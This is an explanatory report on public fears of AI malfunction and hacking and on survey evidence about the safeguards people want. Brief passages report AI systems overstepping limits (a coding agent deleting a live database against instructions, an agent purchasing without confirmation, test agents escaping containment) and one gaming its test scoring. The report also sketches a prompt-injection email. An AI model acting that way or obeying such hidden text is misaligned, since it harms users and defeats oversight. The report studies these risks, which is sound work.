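# Public fear of malfunction and hacking in AI systems, and the protection people expect

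## What can go wrong: malfunction, attack and the difference between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, steer cars, screen loan applications and, increasingly, carry out tasks for people. Large majorities in many countries worry that these systems will break down or be hacked, and people want testing, security, human override, outside checks and accountability. "Failure" and "hacking" each cover several kinds of event with different causes and remedies, so judging whether a system meets these expectations requires more precise terms.

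A *malfunction* occurs when an AI system fails at its task or does harm although nobody is attacking it. An *attack on an AI system* is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave, leak data or stop working, or to steal it. Specialists and lawmakers draw the line in roughly the same place. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves out flaws such as inaccuracy, which cause failures without an adversary. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers malfunctions and attacks in separate paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 15*). One requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Another requires them to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter how they work, and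 lists measures against corrupted training data and deceptive inputs.

Whether a case is a malfunction or an attack depends on its cause, which the damage alone may not reveal. A payment to the wrong account looks the same on a bank statement whether the software misread the account number or a fraudster planted a false one.

### An assistant that reads email and pays bills

An assistant that reads its owner's email and can pay bills is built around an AI model, a program that developers produce by training it on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. The assistant also has a connection to the mailbox, a payment tool, stored notes about earlier bills and perhaps a rule that the owner must approve large sums. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that came out of an international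 conference, uses the term "AI system" for the model and these other parts together. Problems can start in any of them.

The assistant is also an AI agent, because it takes actions as well as giving answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that agenda, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their power to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains that this gives people fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake does damage. If a chatbot gets a due date wrong, its user has time to look at the bill, but an agent may already have acted on the mistake.

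### Wrong answers, breakdowns and unwanted actions

The most familiar malfunction is a wrong answer. For example, an assistant may misread a letter and confidently state that the gas bill is due on the 30th instead of the 13th. Models also make things up, which researchers call hallucination. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Such errors have become less frequent, but those that remain matter a great deal in some fields. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

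In a breakdown of service, the assistant fails even though the model may be working properly. A server may be down, a reply may take too long, or the bank may have changed the format in which it accepts payments. The electricity bill then goes unpaid, and the owner who delegated the payment may learn of it only from the electricity company. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) simulated such faults. They tested agents built on 15 models and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most agents did nearly as well as they did without the faults, which is encouraging, but the simulation covered only some of the faults that occur in practice.

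An agent can also take an action nobody wanted. The assistant might mistake a payment reminder for a new bill and pay twice, or settle an invoice that the owner meant to dispute. Rabanser and colleagues list real examples. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. One of the researchers' own tests involved work similar to paying bills. Agents played airline customer-service staff who could change bookings and issue refunds. Wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models, though the newest models broke the rules much less often.

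A system can fail even when no part is faulty. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. Each step looks normal on its own, but the repair goes wrong.

### What people mean by "AI and hacking"

One way to hack an AI system is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the system reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. For example, an email that looks like an ordinary invoice might contain white text on a white background, which the owner can't see but the model can read, telling the owner's AI assistant to send a year of bank statements to an outside address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls prompt injection particularly difficult to defend against because the instructions arrive in material that neither the user nor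 the developer controls. An email assistant has to read such material to do its job. Stealing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is also an attack on an AI system.

Criminals can also use AI to attack other targets. A fraudster might have a language model write a flawless fake invoice or search a bank's software for weaknesses. The AI system then works as its user intends, and the victim may not even have an AI assistant. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about the assessment, mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill. Casper and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Defenders can use those discoveries too, if they repair the software before somebody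 exploits it.

Finally, an AI agent can break into a system without being told to. Suppose an owner asks the assistant to fetch a missing invoice from a supplier's website. The password no longer works, so the assistant gets in through a security hole, though nobody has attacked it or told it to attack. Pan and colleagues point to recent tests of agents' hacking skills in which agents got past their containment, or used a network connection that happened to be open, and affected real systems outside the test. The testers had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards. Pan and colleagues class these incidents as reliability failures because the agents operated outside the conditions specified for the test. That seems right. The supplier experiences an attack, but the assistant has malfunctioned by taking an unwanted action, with a worse outcome than usual.

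Strictly speaking, only the email with the hidden instruction is a matter of protecting the AI system. Criminal use calls for models that refuse to help and stronger defences at the bank. A break-in by an agent calls for tight limits on what the agent can access.

Polls often fail to distinguish these situations, and specialists sometimes do too. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, treats AI errors, loss of control and cybersecurity as separate risks. Under cybersecurity, though, it groups growing vulnerability to attack with AI that lowers the barriers for attackers. It also quotes a survey by the security firm Darktrace in which 88% of security professionals expected "AI cyberthreats" to continue affecting their organisations. Respondents could have had a poisoned email, an AI-written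 scam or a runaway agent in mind, so the percentage alone doesn't show which problem they want fixed.

### Reliability and robustness

*Reliability* is how consistently a system does its task correctly over many uses. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, takes its definition from an international standard: the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A claim about reliability can be tested only when each of those phrases has been made specific. Pan and colleagues ask for a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For example, calling the assistant 99.9% reliable means very little until its maker defines failure (any payment of the wrong amount, to the wrong payee or after the due date), describes the conditions (bills in English that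 arrive as PDF files), and states how many payments the figure is based on and over how many months.

An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are predictable, which matters to the owner. If an assistant handles 90% of bills correctly and always fails on handwritten ones, the owner can learn to pay those by hand, but if it fails at random, the owner has to check every bill and loses much of the benefit of using it. Rabanser and colleagues had agents repeat each task five times and found that an agent able to solve a task often failed to solve it again. Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only a little.

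*Robustness* is how well a system keeps working on unusual or deliberately manipulated input. NIST uses a broader definition, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", while Tegmark and colleagues explicitly include both unfamiliar input and input designed to cause failure. Robustness therefore concerns both malfunction and attack. A bill in an odd layout and a bill with hidden text both test the assistant's robustness, but an assistant that copes with the first may not cope with the second. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, measured robustness only to natural variation and accidental faults, so a good score on their tests is not evidence that a system can resist hackers.

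### Why ordinary software methods carry over only in part

In a conventional bill-paying program, the programmer writes the rules into the code, such as a rule to ask the owner if the amount exceeds €500. A reviewer can compare a requirement with the line that implements it. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of the desired behaviour.

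The reviewer of a trained model has no written rule to compare with a specification. The model's behaviour comes from a vast collection of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them contains the rule for payment reminders. Usually no full specification exists either. The developer wants the assistant to pay the bills its owner would want paid, and nobody can write that down completely. Substitutes for the real aim can go badly wrong. Tegmark and colleagues describe an AI system that exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work to pass the tests without solving the problems. They judged that formal verification could not yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that even a model's developers often cannot explain its behaviour, predict particular failures or show that those failures will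 not occur.

AI systems can also fail on input unlike their training data. A model learns from examples, and its behaviour on anything very different is hard to predict. Image classifiers, for instance, mislabel pictures when the lighting or the background changes. Even small changes can cause errors in language models. Rabanser and colleagues found that many of these models coped well with real technical faults but were sensitive to rewording of the kind that turns "cancel my subscription" into "end my plan". A conventional program given a bill in an unknown format will often stop with an error message, whereas a model may well produce a plausible but wrong amount, which is harder to notice.

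Systems that learn from data also give attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers can tamper with the training data, craft inputs that exploit the statistical patterns a model relies on, or extract private information it retained from training.

Still, much of ordinary software engineering applies. The assistant's payment tool is ordinary software, and its €500 limit holds whatever the model does, so long as the model cannot change it. Pan and colleagues argue that established engineering methods remain usable: listing the ways each part can fail, testing under stress, monitoring in daily use, and recording every failure and its repair. Some terms take on new meanings, so a repair may now mean retraining the model. Evidence also goes out of date quickly, because a new model version, a changed instruction or a different tool can invalidate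 earlier results. Engineers then have to retest the affected parts.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose the assistant gets any one payment wrong with chance *p*. It gets that payment right with chance 1 − *p*. If the payments are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the others, the chance of getting *n* payments right in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. What remains is the chance of at least one failure:

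1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an AI assistant has a 0.1% chance of failing on each action (*p* = 0.1%), the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions (*n* = 1,000) is about 63%, because 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37. The chance is below 100% even though the average number of failures is exactly one, because some owners will have two or three failures and others none. An assistant that takes three actions a day reaches 1,000 in about eleven months. Cutting *p* to 0.01% lowers the chance of at least one failure to roughly 10%.

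Errors may not be independent. Suppose they come from the layout of a bill, so that the assistant misreads a given supplier's layout either every time or never, and each layout has a 0.1% chance of being misread. An owner with ten suppliers, each sending 100 bills, then has only about a 1% chance of seeing any failure. Each misread layout, however, causes 100 wrong payments. The average is still one failure per thousand payments, but all the failures fall on a few owners. Failures can also cluster across households. If a million assistants share one model and a large electricity company redesigns its bill, many of them may go wrong in the same week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of such correlated failures among agents that share a model or tools, but notes that evidence from systems in use is limited.

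Dependence also weakens an obvious remedy, a second AI model that checks the first. Suppose the assistant makes an error on one payment in 100 and the checker misses one error in 100. Multiplying the two gives one undetected error in 10,000 payments. But experiments that Pan and colleagues cite found that agents running on the same model tend to fail together. If the checker misses every error the assistant makes, the true figure is one in 100, the same as with no checker. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying reliabilities unless somebody has shown that the failures are independent.

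An attacker can deliberately raise *p*, the chance of failure. A fraudster can choose the email most likely to work, send it to thousands of assistants, and reuse whatever succeeds. Even a low failure rate in everyday use is therefore a poor guide to how often the same assistant will fail under attack.

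## Finding out what people fear

To learn what people fear, researchers have to ask them, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Surveys measure *perceived risk*, which is how likely and how bad people say they believe a harm to be. This is different from how often a system fails, which engineers can measure without asking the public. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys.

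Some researchers give people a list of risks, some ask them to rate statements about the future, and some ask them to name the dangers in their own words. Fear of hacking looks almost universal when people are given a list, but much rarer when they have to think of the danger themselves.

### Handing people a list of risks

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries. The team works at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped to pay for the research. The survey ran online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with at least 1,001 people in each country. Respondents rated their concern about 13 possible negative outcomes of AI. Cybersecurity risks, with hacking and malware as examples, came top at 85%, and system failure reached 79%. These are the outcomes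 closest to malfunction and attack, with bias, the lowest-ranked item, for comparison:

| Possible negative outcome | Concerned | Experienced or observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85% | 44% |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82% | 41% |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81% | 40% |
| System failure | 79% | 46% |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77% | 54% |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% | 31% |

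The 85% counted as "concerned" can include both someone who hopes their bank is being careful and someone who refuses to bank online. Respondents chose among five answers, from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", and the researchers counted everyone who answered "to a moderate extent" or higher. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, average concern across the risks was 3.4 on the five-point scale in 2024, closer to moderate (3) than to large (4).

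People also expressed concern about nearly everything on the list. They could report as many worries as they liked, so the order of the items is probably more informative than the level of concern about any one of them. Either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact ranked first in almost every country. The exceptions were China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, where job loss ranked first or tied for first.

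The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four topics: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion. Only those who reported some experience with their assigned topic then answered the question about bad outcomes. That was 59% for AI in general and 50% for generative AI, but only 21% for AI in hiring and 18% for AI in healthcare. Of those who answered, 44% reported a cybersecurity problem caused by AI. If the four groups were equally large, about 37% of all respondents answered, so this 44% is roughly 16% of the whole sample. The survey doesn't show whether the respondents who did not answer had experienced such a problem.

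The random assignment also affected what people had in mind. About a quarter of them were thinking of software that helps doctors diagnose cancer, and another quarter of software that helps managers choose staff. None of the four topics was an assistant that can spend its owner's money. The phrase "cybersecurity risks" is as ambiguous as "AI cyberthreats" in the Darktrace survey of security professionals. The 85% is good evidence of widespread unease about AI and hacking, but a company that sells an email assistant can't use it to estimate how many customers worry about a poisoned invoice.

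The national samples matched official statistics on age, gender and region fairly closely. But in eight countries the researchers had trouble reaching people over 65, and respondents in emerging economies had more education than the general population. Gillespie and colleagues checked whether age and education explained the differences between countries, and the differences remained.

Because the 2022 survey used many of the same questions, the list also shows a trend. Concern about risks rose in nine of the 17 countries and fell in none. The share of concerned people rose from 67% to 85% in the Netherlands and from 65% to 79% in Germany. A fixed list is most useful for tracking such changes because, whatever "concerned" means to respondents, it probably meant much the same two years earlier.

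### Rating how likely and how bad

A single question about concern mixes two judgements: how likely something is and how bad it would be. An owner may think the assistant is quite likely to pay a bill late but not mind much, and may think a thief is unlikely to empty the account but that it would be disastrous. Brauner and colleagues measured the two judgements separately in *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2023). Four specialists in technology forecasting wrote 38 statements about what AI will do or be, and 122 people in Germany rated each one for how likely it was and how good or bad it would be. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100 and plotted every statement on a map.

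Of all 38 statements, "Be hackable" received the highest likelihood score (+61) and the lowest evaluation (−79). These scores are average positions on a scale, not percentages of people. Participants chose from four answers, scored −100, −33, +33 and +100, so +61 is slightly below the midpoint between the two positive answers.

The sample was small and far from representative. The researchers shared the survey link by email, messaging services and social networks. Two thirds of the participants were women, and the average age was 34. Nearly all software connected to the internet is hackable, so a security engineer would agree that AI will be hackable without expecting any particular attack. The +61 therefore does not measure how often people think attacks will succeed. The survey also left out ordinary malfunction, since no statement described an AI system that breaks down or gives wrong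 answers.

A later study used a much better sample. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public, chosen to resemble the population, with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71 about the next ten years, on their likelihood, personal risk, benefit, and whether they would be good or bad overall.

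The list no longer included "be hackable". The nearest scenario was that AI "is misused by criminals", which the public rated the riskiest and the worst of all 71. The public thought only self-driving cars were more likely. The experts also ranked criminal misuse first for risk and for badness, and they rated it more likely (+91 against +68) and riskier (+78 against +68) than the public did. Yet the experts saw less risk on average across all scenarios, with a mean score of +19 compared with +35 for the public.

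The two groups disagreed about loss of control. The public thought it somewhat likely that humans would lose control of AI within ten years (+18), while the experts thought it somewhat unlikely (−24). However, the experts' figures for single scenarios are not very reliable. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any given one, compared with more than 230 members of the public. The experts also answered before AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and might answer differently now.

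### Asking people to name the dangers themselves

Lists and ratings can only measure fears that the researchers thought of. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) used everyday situations instead. The researchers surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 and asked them to imagine a chatbot called Waso, which they invented so that opinions about real products such as ChatGPT would not affect the answers. In one situation, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes. In another, somebody preparing a quiz asks for a list of African countries that start with K.

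The researchers built 24 scenarios, each combining a use of the chatbot with a way it could go wrong. They took the scenarios from publicly reported incidents and from an existing classification of failures, which includes made-up answers, poor training data and malicious use. Eight specialists checked which failure each scenario illustrated. The researchers then surveyed participants about which failures they were aware of, how likely they thought these were, and who they thought should deal with the risks.

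Participants readily named problems that users can see on the screen, such as made-up answers and poor output. They were often unaware of problems that begin earlier, for instance in how a developer collects and uses data, and they rarely mentioned malicious use. Even so, Li and colleagues report that participants identified a wider variety of risks across the different situations than earlier research on public awareness had suggested.

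The sample and the scenarios limit what these results can show. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Such people probably use digital tools more confidently than the average American. The 960 participants were also spread over 24 scenarios, or about 40 for each, which is enough to find common worries but not to rank them precisely. Waso only answers questions and has no mailbox or access to a bank account, so participants had little reason to think of anyone trying to take it over. Li and colleagues left out a similar type of failure, in which an attacker manipulates a chatbot through cleverly written input, because it overlapped with other types.

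### Why lists and open questions disagree

In the Melbourne survey, 85% of people were concerned about cybersecurity, while few people in the Carnegie Mellon survey raised malicious use. These results are compatible because people only have to recognise a danger on a list and agree that it is worrying, but they have to think of it themselves when the question is open. What comes to mind depends on the situation, so someone cooking for a guest with an allergy thinks of nuts rather than criminals.

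Point of view also matters. The scenarios cast the participant as an ordinary user with a harmless purpose, so malicious use is something other people do elsewhere. When "cybersecurity risks" appears on a list, respondents can include every data breach and scam they have ever read about. The two phrases also cover different events, since stealing customer records from an AI company is a cybersecurity risk but not a malicious use of the chatbot.

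Gillespie and colleagues settled on their list after a pilot in which they asked open questions about the risks of AI, so the list did not necessarily create the fear. More plausibly, most people have a real but dormant worry about hacking, which they express when somebody mentions it but seldom apply to the tool they are using. For the maker of an email assistant, people's failure to apply the worry to the tool is the more troubling part, because a customer who fears hackers in general may still let the assistant open every attachment.

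The best method depends on the purpose. An open question about a concrete situation works best for discovering worries that nobody on the design team has thought of, or for seeing which dangers users will watch for without help. It has to come before any list, because a list would suggest answers. A list with fixed wording is better for comparing countries or years, provided the report gives the whole range of answers and not just the share who are at least moderately concerned. A company deciding what to fix first needs separate ratings of how likely and how bad each problem is, because a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster call for different remedies.

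Survey questions about malfunction and hacking should describe a specific event. If a company asks "How concerned are you about cybersecurity?", many people will say they are concerned, but the company will learn little about what they fear. It could ask customers to imagine an email with hidden text that makes the assistant send their bank statements to a stranger, and then ask how likely they think this is in the coming year and how bad it would be. Asking the same questions about an assistant that misreads the amount on a gas bill would show whether customers fear attack more than malfunction. The answers would not show how often either event actually happens.

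### People who misuse AI and machines that act alone

Another method is to ask people which of two fears is greater. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on September 30, asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% of respondents, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

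Human misuse led even though the poll came out after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. This result fits the German ratings, in which misuse by criminals ranked above loss of control. But a forced choice shows only which fear is greater. Many of the 52% must also worry about AI itself, since 73% of all respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Neither option covers an AI system that fails in an ordinary way or one that a hacker has taken over, so someone afraid of a hijacked assistant might reasonably have picked either.

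Experts also rank misuse high, though they answered a different question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts gave their judgements separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Over three rounds, they rated 24 risks for the next five years. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they do now, the five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

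"Cyberattacks" here means attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, not attacks on AI systems, so the result doesn't show whether the public is right to fear a hacked assistant. The top level of the scale, catastrophic harm, means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching it. If a million assistants each lost their owners $100, the damage would be $100 million, a thousandth of that threshold. A household may therefore sensibly worry most about losses that are very small on this scale.

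Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The same is true of the German experts' figures. A public fear gains some support when experts share it, as they do with criminal misuse. But the experts may be wrong when they disagree with the public, particularly about new technology with a short record.

### What the psychology of risk explains

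Psychologists have long asked why some dangers frighten people more than one would expect from accident statistics. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein helped develop the psychometric model, in which people rate hazards on several scales and researchers look for patterns. Explanations in this tradition include dread (a gut-level horror of catastrophe), unfamiliarity and lack of control. People may also judge a machine's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a human, an idea often called algorithm aversion. Some results from the surveys above bear on these ideas, though the surveys were not designed to test them.

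Dread alone doesn't predict how the public ranked the risks in the 71 German scenarios. The most dreadful scenario is surely that AI destroys humanity, yet its public risk score was only +42, well below the +68 for criminal misuse. This may be because people also thought it unlikely (−20). Brauner and colleagues cite research on cloud computing in which laypeople, more than experts, felt a general dread of abstract technical threats. "Cybersecurity risks" is a very abstract threat, so dread may well contribute to the high figures on lists.

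Unfamiliarity may account for some general unease about AI, but it is a poor explanation for the fear of hackers. In the countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, concern rose between 2022 and 2024 even as the share of employees who use AI at work grew from 54% to 67%. People in Japan rated their own knowledge of AI lowest of all 47 countries, yet Japan tied with China for the lowest concern about risks. Li and colleagues also mention a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. The German experts were calmer on average, which fits the idea that familiarity reduces fear, but they feared criminal misuse more than the public did.

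Lack of control explains these fears somewhat better. The German public gave AI that makes medical diagnoses a risk score of +21, and AI that decides on treatments +46. AI that gives advice in uncertain times scored +20, and AI that makes independent decisions affecting people's lives +53. In both pairs, the perceived risk more than doubles when the machine takes over the decision. Biały and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the wider literature: people tend to support AI that extends human abilities and to be more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgement. By this reasoning, an assistant that drafts a payment for approval should frighten people less than one that sends it. But AI that controls food production scored only +20, and AI that determines how cities are built +14, perhaps because people felt they had never controlled those things.

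These results don't show whether people judge machines more harshly than humans, because the questions covered only AI. In the Melbourne survey, people with relevant experience reported inaccurate outcomes more often than cybersecurity problems (54% against 44%), yet inaccuracy caused less concern. People might be somewhat tolerant of machine error, but it is equally possible that the errors were small. A survey experiment, in which different groups receive different versions of a question, could settle whether people judge machines more harshly. Researchers would tell half the participants that a bookkeeper had paid a bill twice and the other half that an AI assistant had done so. They would then ask both groups how serious the mistake was and whether they would trust the bookkeeper or assistant with the next bill. About 12% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used experiments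 of this general kind.

The affect heuristic, another idea from the same tradition, has clearer support. According to this theory, people judge a technology by their overall feeling about it, so one they like seems both useful and safe. The German data are consistent with this. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. Among the experts, the correlation was only −0.30.

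An overall feeling about AI can't explain everything either, since many people evidently have both hopes and fears. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies were about as concerned about risks as those in advanced economies (78% and 79%), but far more of them thought that the benefits outweighed the risks (50% against 38%). In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, concern about risks was only weakly linked to lower trust in AI, with a strength of 0.08. The link with trust was stronger for expected benefits (0.23) and strongest for belief in adequate laws and in the organisations behind AI (0.62). These associations do not prove cause and effect, but they suggest that a company will gain little trust if it only soothes its customers' fears, and that visible safeguards may build more.

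## Finding out which counter-measures people want

Someone who fears that their AI assistant will empty their bank account might want a spending limit, a stop button, a government inspector or a promise of compensation. Each of these is a *counter-measure*, meaning any technical, organisational or legal measure intended to prevent, limit or remedy a malfunction or an attack. Pollsters have asked about many counter-measures, and large majorities support most of them. The size of the majority depends considerably on the wording, and few pollsters ask what people would give up to get them.

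### What the main surveys asked

The Melbourne survey of late 2024 covers the most countries. Gillespie and colleagues gave respondents eight statements that began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system" and ended with a condition. Agreement was highest, at 86%, for the right to keep one's own data out of the system. It was 84% for monitoring of the system's accuracy and reliability, 84% for a human's ability to correct or override it, and 82% for clear accountability if something goes wrong. Assurance by an independent third party had the lowest agreement, at 74%.

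Seven of the eight results fall between 82% and 86%, too close together to show which safeguard a company should build first. The figures also include people who only "somewhat" agreed. Because "more willing" is a comparison, someone who would never give an assistant access to a bank account can still agree that monitoring would make the idea slightly more acceptable. The upward trend is more reliable than the level of agreement. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, average agreement rose from 72% to 80%, with an increase in every country.

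Most of the later polls come from the United States and ask about laws for AI developers, not about personal trust. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey that the polling company Verasight funded itself. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, included a question about an off switch in its survey of likely voters, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, includes a question on proof of safety. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Quinnipiac's poll on whether people fear human misuse or autonomous agents more also asked about safety standards.

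| Demand | Support | Source | Sample | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | 89% | Verasight | 1,690 US adults | June 2026 |
| A third party must review the most powerful systems before release | 89% | Verasight | 1,690 US adults | June 2026 |
| The federal government may block a risky system | 80% | Verasight | 1,690 US adults | June 2026 |
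| The most powerful systems must have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters | June 2026 |
| Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | September 2026 |
| Keeping AI under human control should be a government priority | about 80% | Labow | 2,140 US adults | September 2026 |
| Companies must prove that systems are safe before release | 76% | Demand Progress | 2,000 US adults | October 2025 |

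Gallup found much the same in a national survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an organisation that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

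Several sponsors have an interest in the results. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but its *New Polling* quotes an official of the AI Policy Network, a group that presses for AI legislation, who refers to "our polling" and calls for new laws. Demand Progress is also a campaign group. SCSP probably has an interest in faster development, which makes the 80% more convincing. KPMG, which helped to pay for the Melbourne survey, belongs to an industry that could sell independent checks of AI systems, yet those checks scored lowest in that survey.

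Campaigning sponsors did not get visibly higher numbers than the others. Their influence is easier to see in the questions they choose and the result they put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute used web panels that people join by choice, and its margin of error (±4.2 points) doesn't account for how such people differ from everyone else. AP-NORC used a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Both methods produce majorities of around 80%, which is good evidence that the majority exists, though not that it is exactly 80% or 86%.

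### How wording moves the result

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. These are five of the eight questions, with the off switch for comparison:

| Question | For the safeguard | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% | 9% |
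| Choose: mandatory safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Support or oppose: companies must run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Choose: required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Choose: government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Support or oppose: government experts test models for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Support for the off switch was highest when the question format was simplest. Respondents read "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" and agreed, disagreed or said they were not sure. They saw no counter-argument. The institute did not define the switch, so one person may have imagined a plug in a wall and another a company cutting off its customers' access.

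Bare statements are also prone to *agreement bias*, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a questioner says. Pollsters can measure it by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 20% of that half agreed that companies should be free to build powerful AI without an off switch. Since 86% and 20% add up to 106%, at least 6% of people would agree with either version. The institute asked only one version, so nobody knows how much of the 86% is due to agreement bias. But only 6% were opposed, so a majority would almost certainly still agree after correcting for this bias.

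Another of the institute's statements got 84%, but it combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with the proposal that Congress should ensure somebody deals with it. A voter who doubts the claim but likes the proposal can't express both views in one answer.

The eight questions describe different proposals, so the 19-point range across them is not due to wording alone. Two of the proposals concern safety tests before release, and both came with arguments from supporters and critics. Requiring companies to run the tests got 71%, while having government experts run them got 59%. Some of that gap may reflect distrust of government. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to describe one proposal in two ways to two randomly chosen groups.

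A *forced choice* avoids agreement bias by making people pick between two options, but the result depends on what the other option is. When the institute offered a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose it over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safeguards. A campaigner could truthfully report either number. The 78% for mandatory safeguards has the same weakness, because few people would defend the alternative, which placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users and none on the companies.

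Removing a middle option has a similar effect. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey of 2,010 adults in January 2026. When respondents could choose strict rules, minimal rules or a balanced approach, 36% chose strict rules and 53% the balanced approach. The pollsters then asked the balanced group which way they leaned, "even if only slightly", and added their answers to the totals. This raised support for strict rules to 69%, the figure in the campaign's summary, although almost half of those supporters had first chosen the balanced approach.

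Earlier questions can affect how people answer later ones. In Demand Progress's published results, the question on proof of safety comes directly after one about whether people could soon use AI in dangerous ways, with chemical weapons and blackmail among the examples. Someone who has just thought about chemical weapons is probably more inclined to demand proof.

The answer options a survey offers also affect its results. Verasight's published results on the three safeguards include no "not sure" answer, so the 89% in support and the 11% opposed add up to 100%. On the AI Policy Institute's eight questions, 12% to 18% of respondents said they were not sure. If Verasight had offered that option, its figures would probably have been several points lower.

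This may help to explain an apparent contradiction about independent checks, which came last in the Melbourne survey but got 89% in Verasight's. The Melbourne statement mentioned only assurance by "an independent third party", which could mean a respected laboratory or a firm the maker has hired. Verasight described a review of the most powerful systems before release, which is easier to picture. The samples and dates also differ, so wording is a likely but unproven explanation.

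### Asking what people would give up

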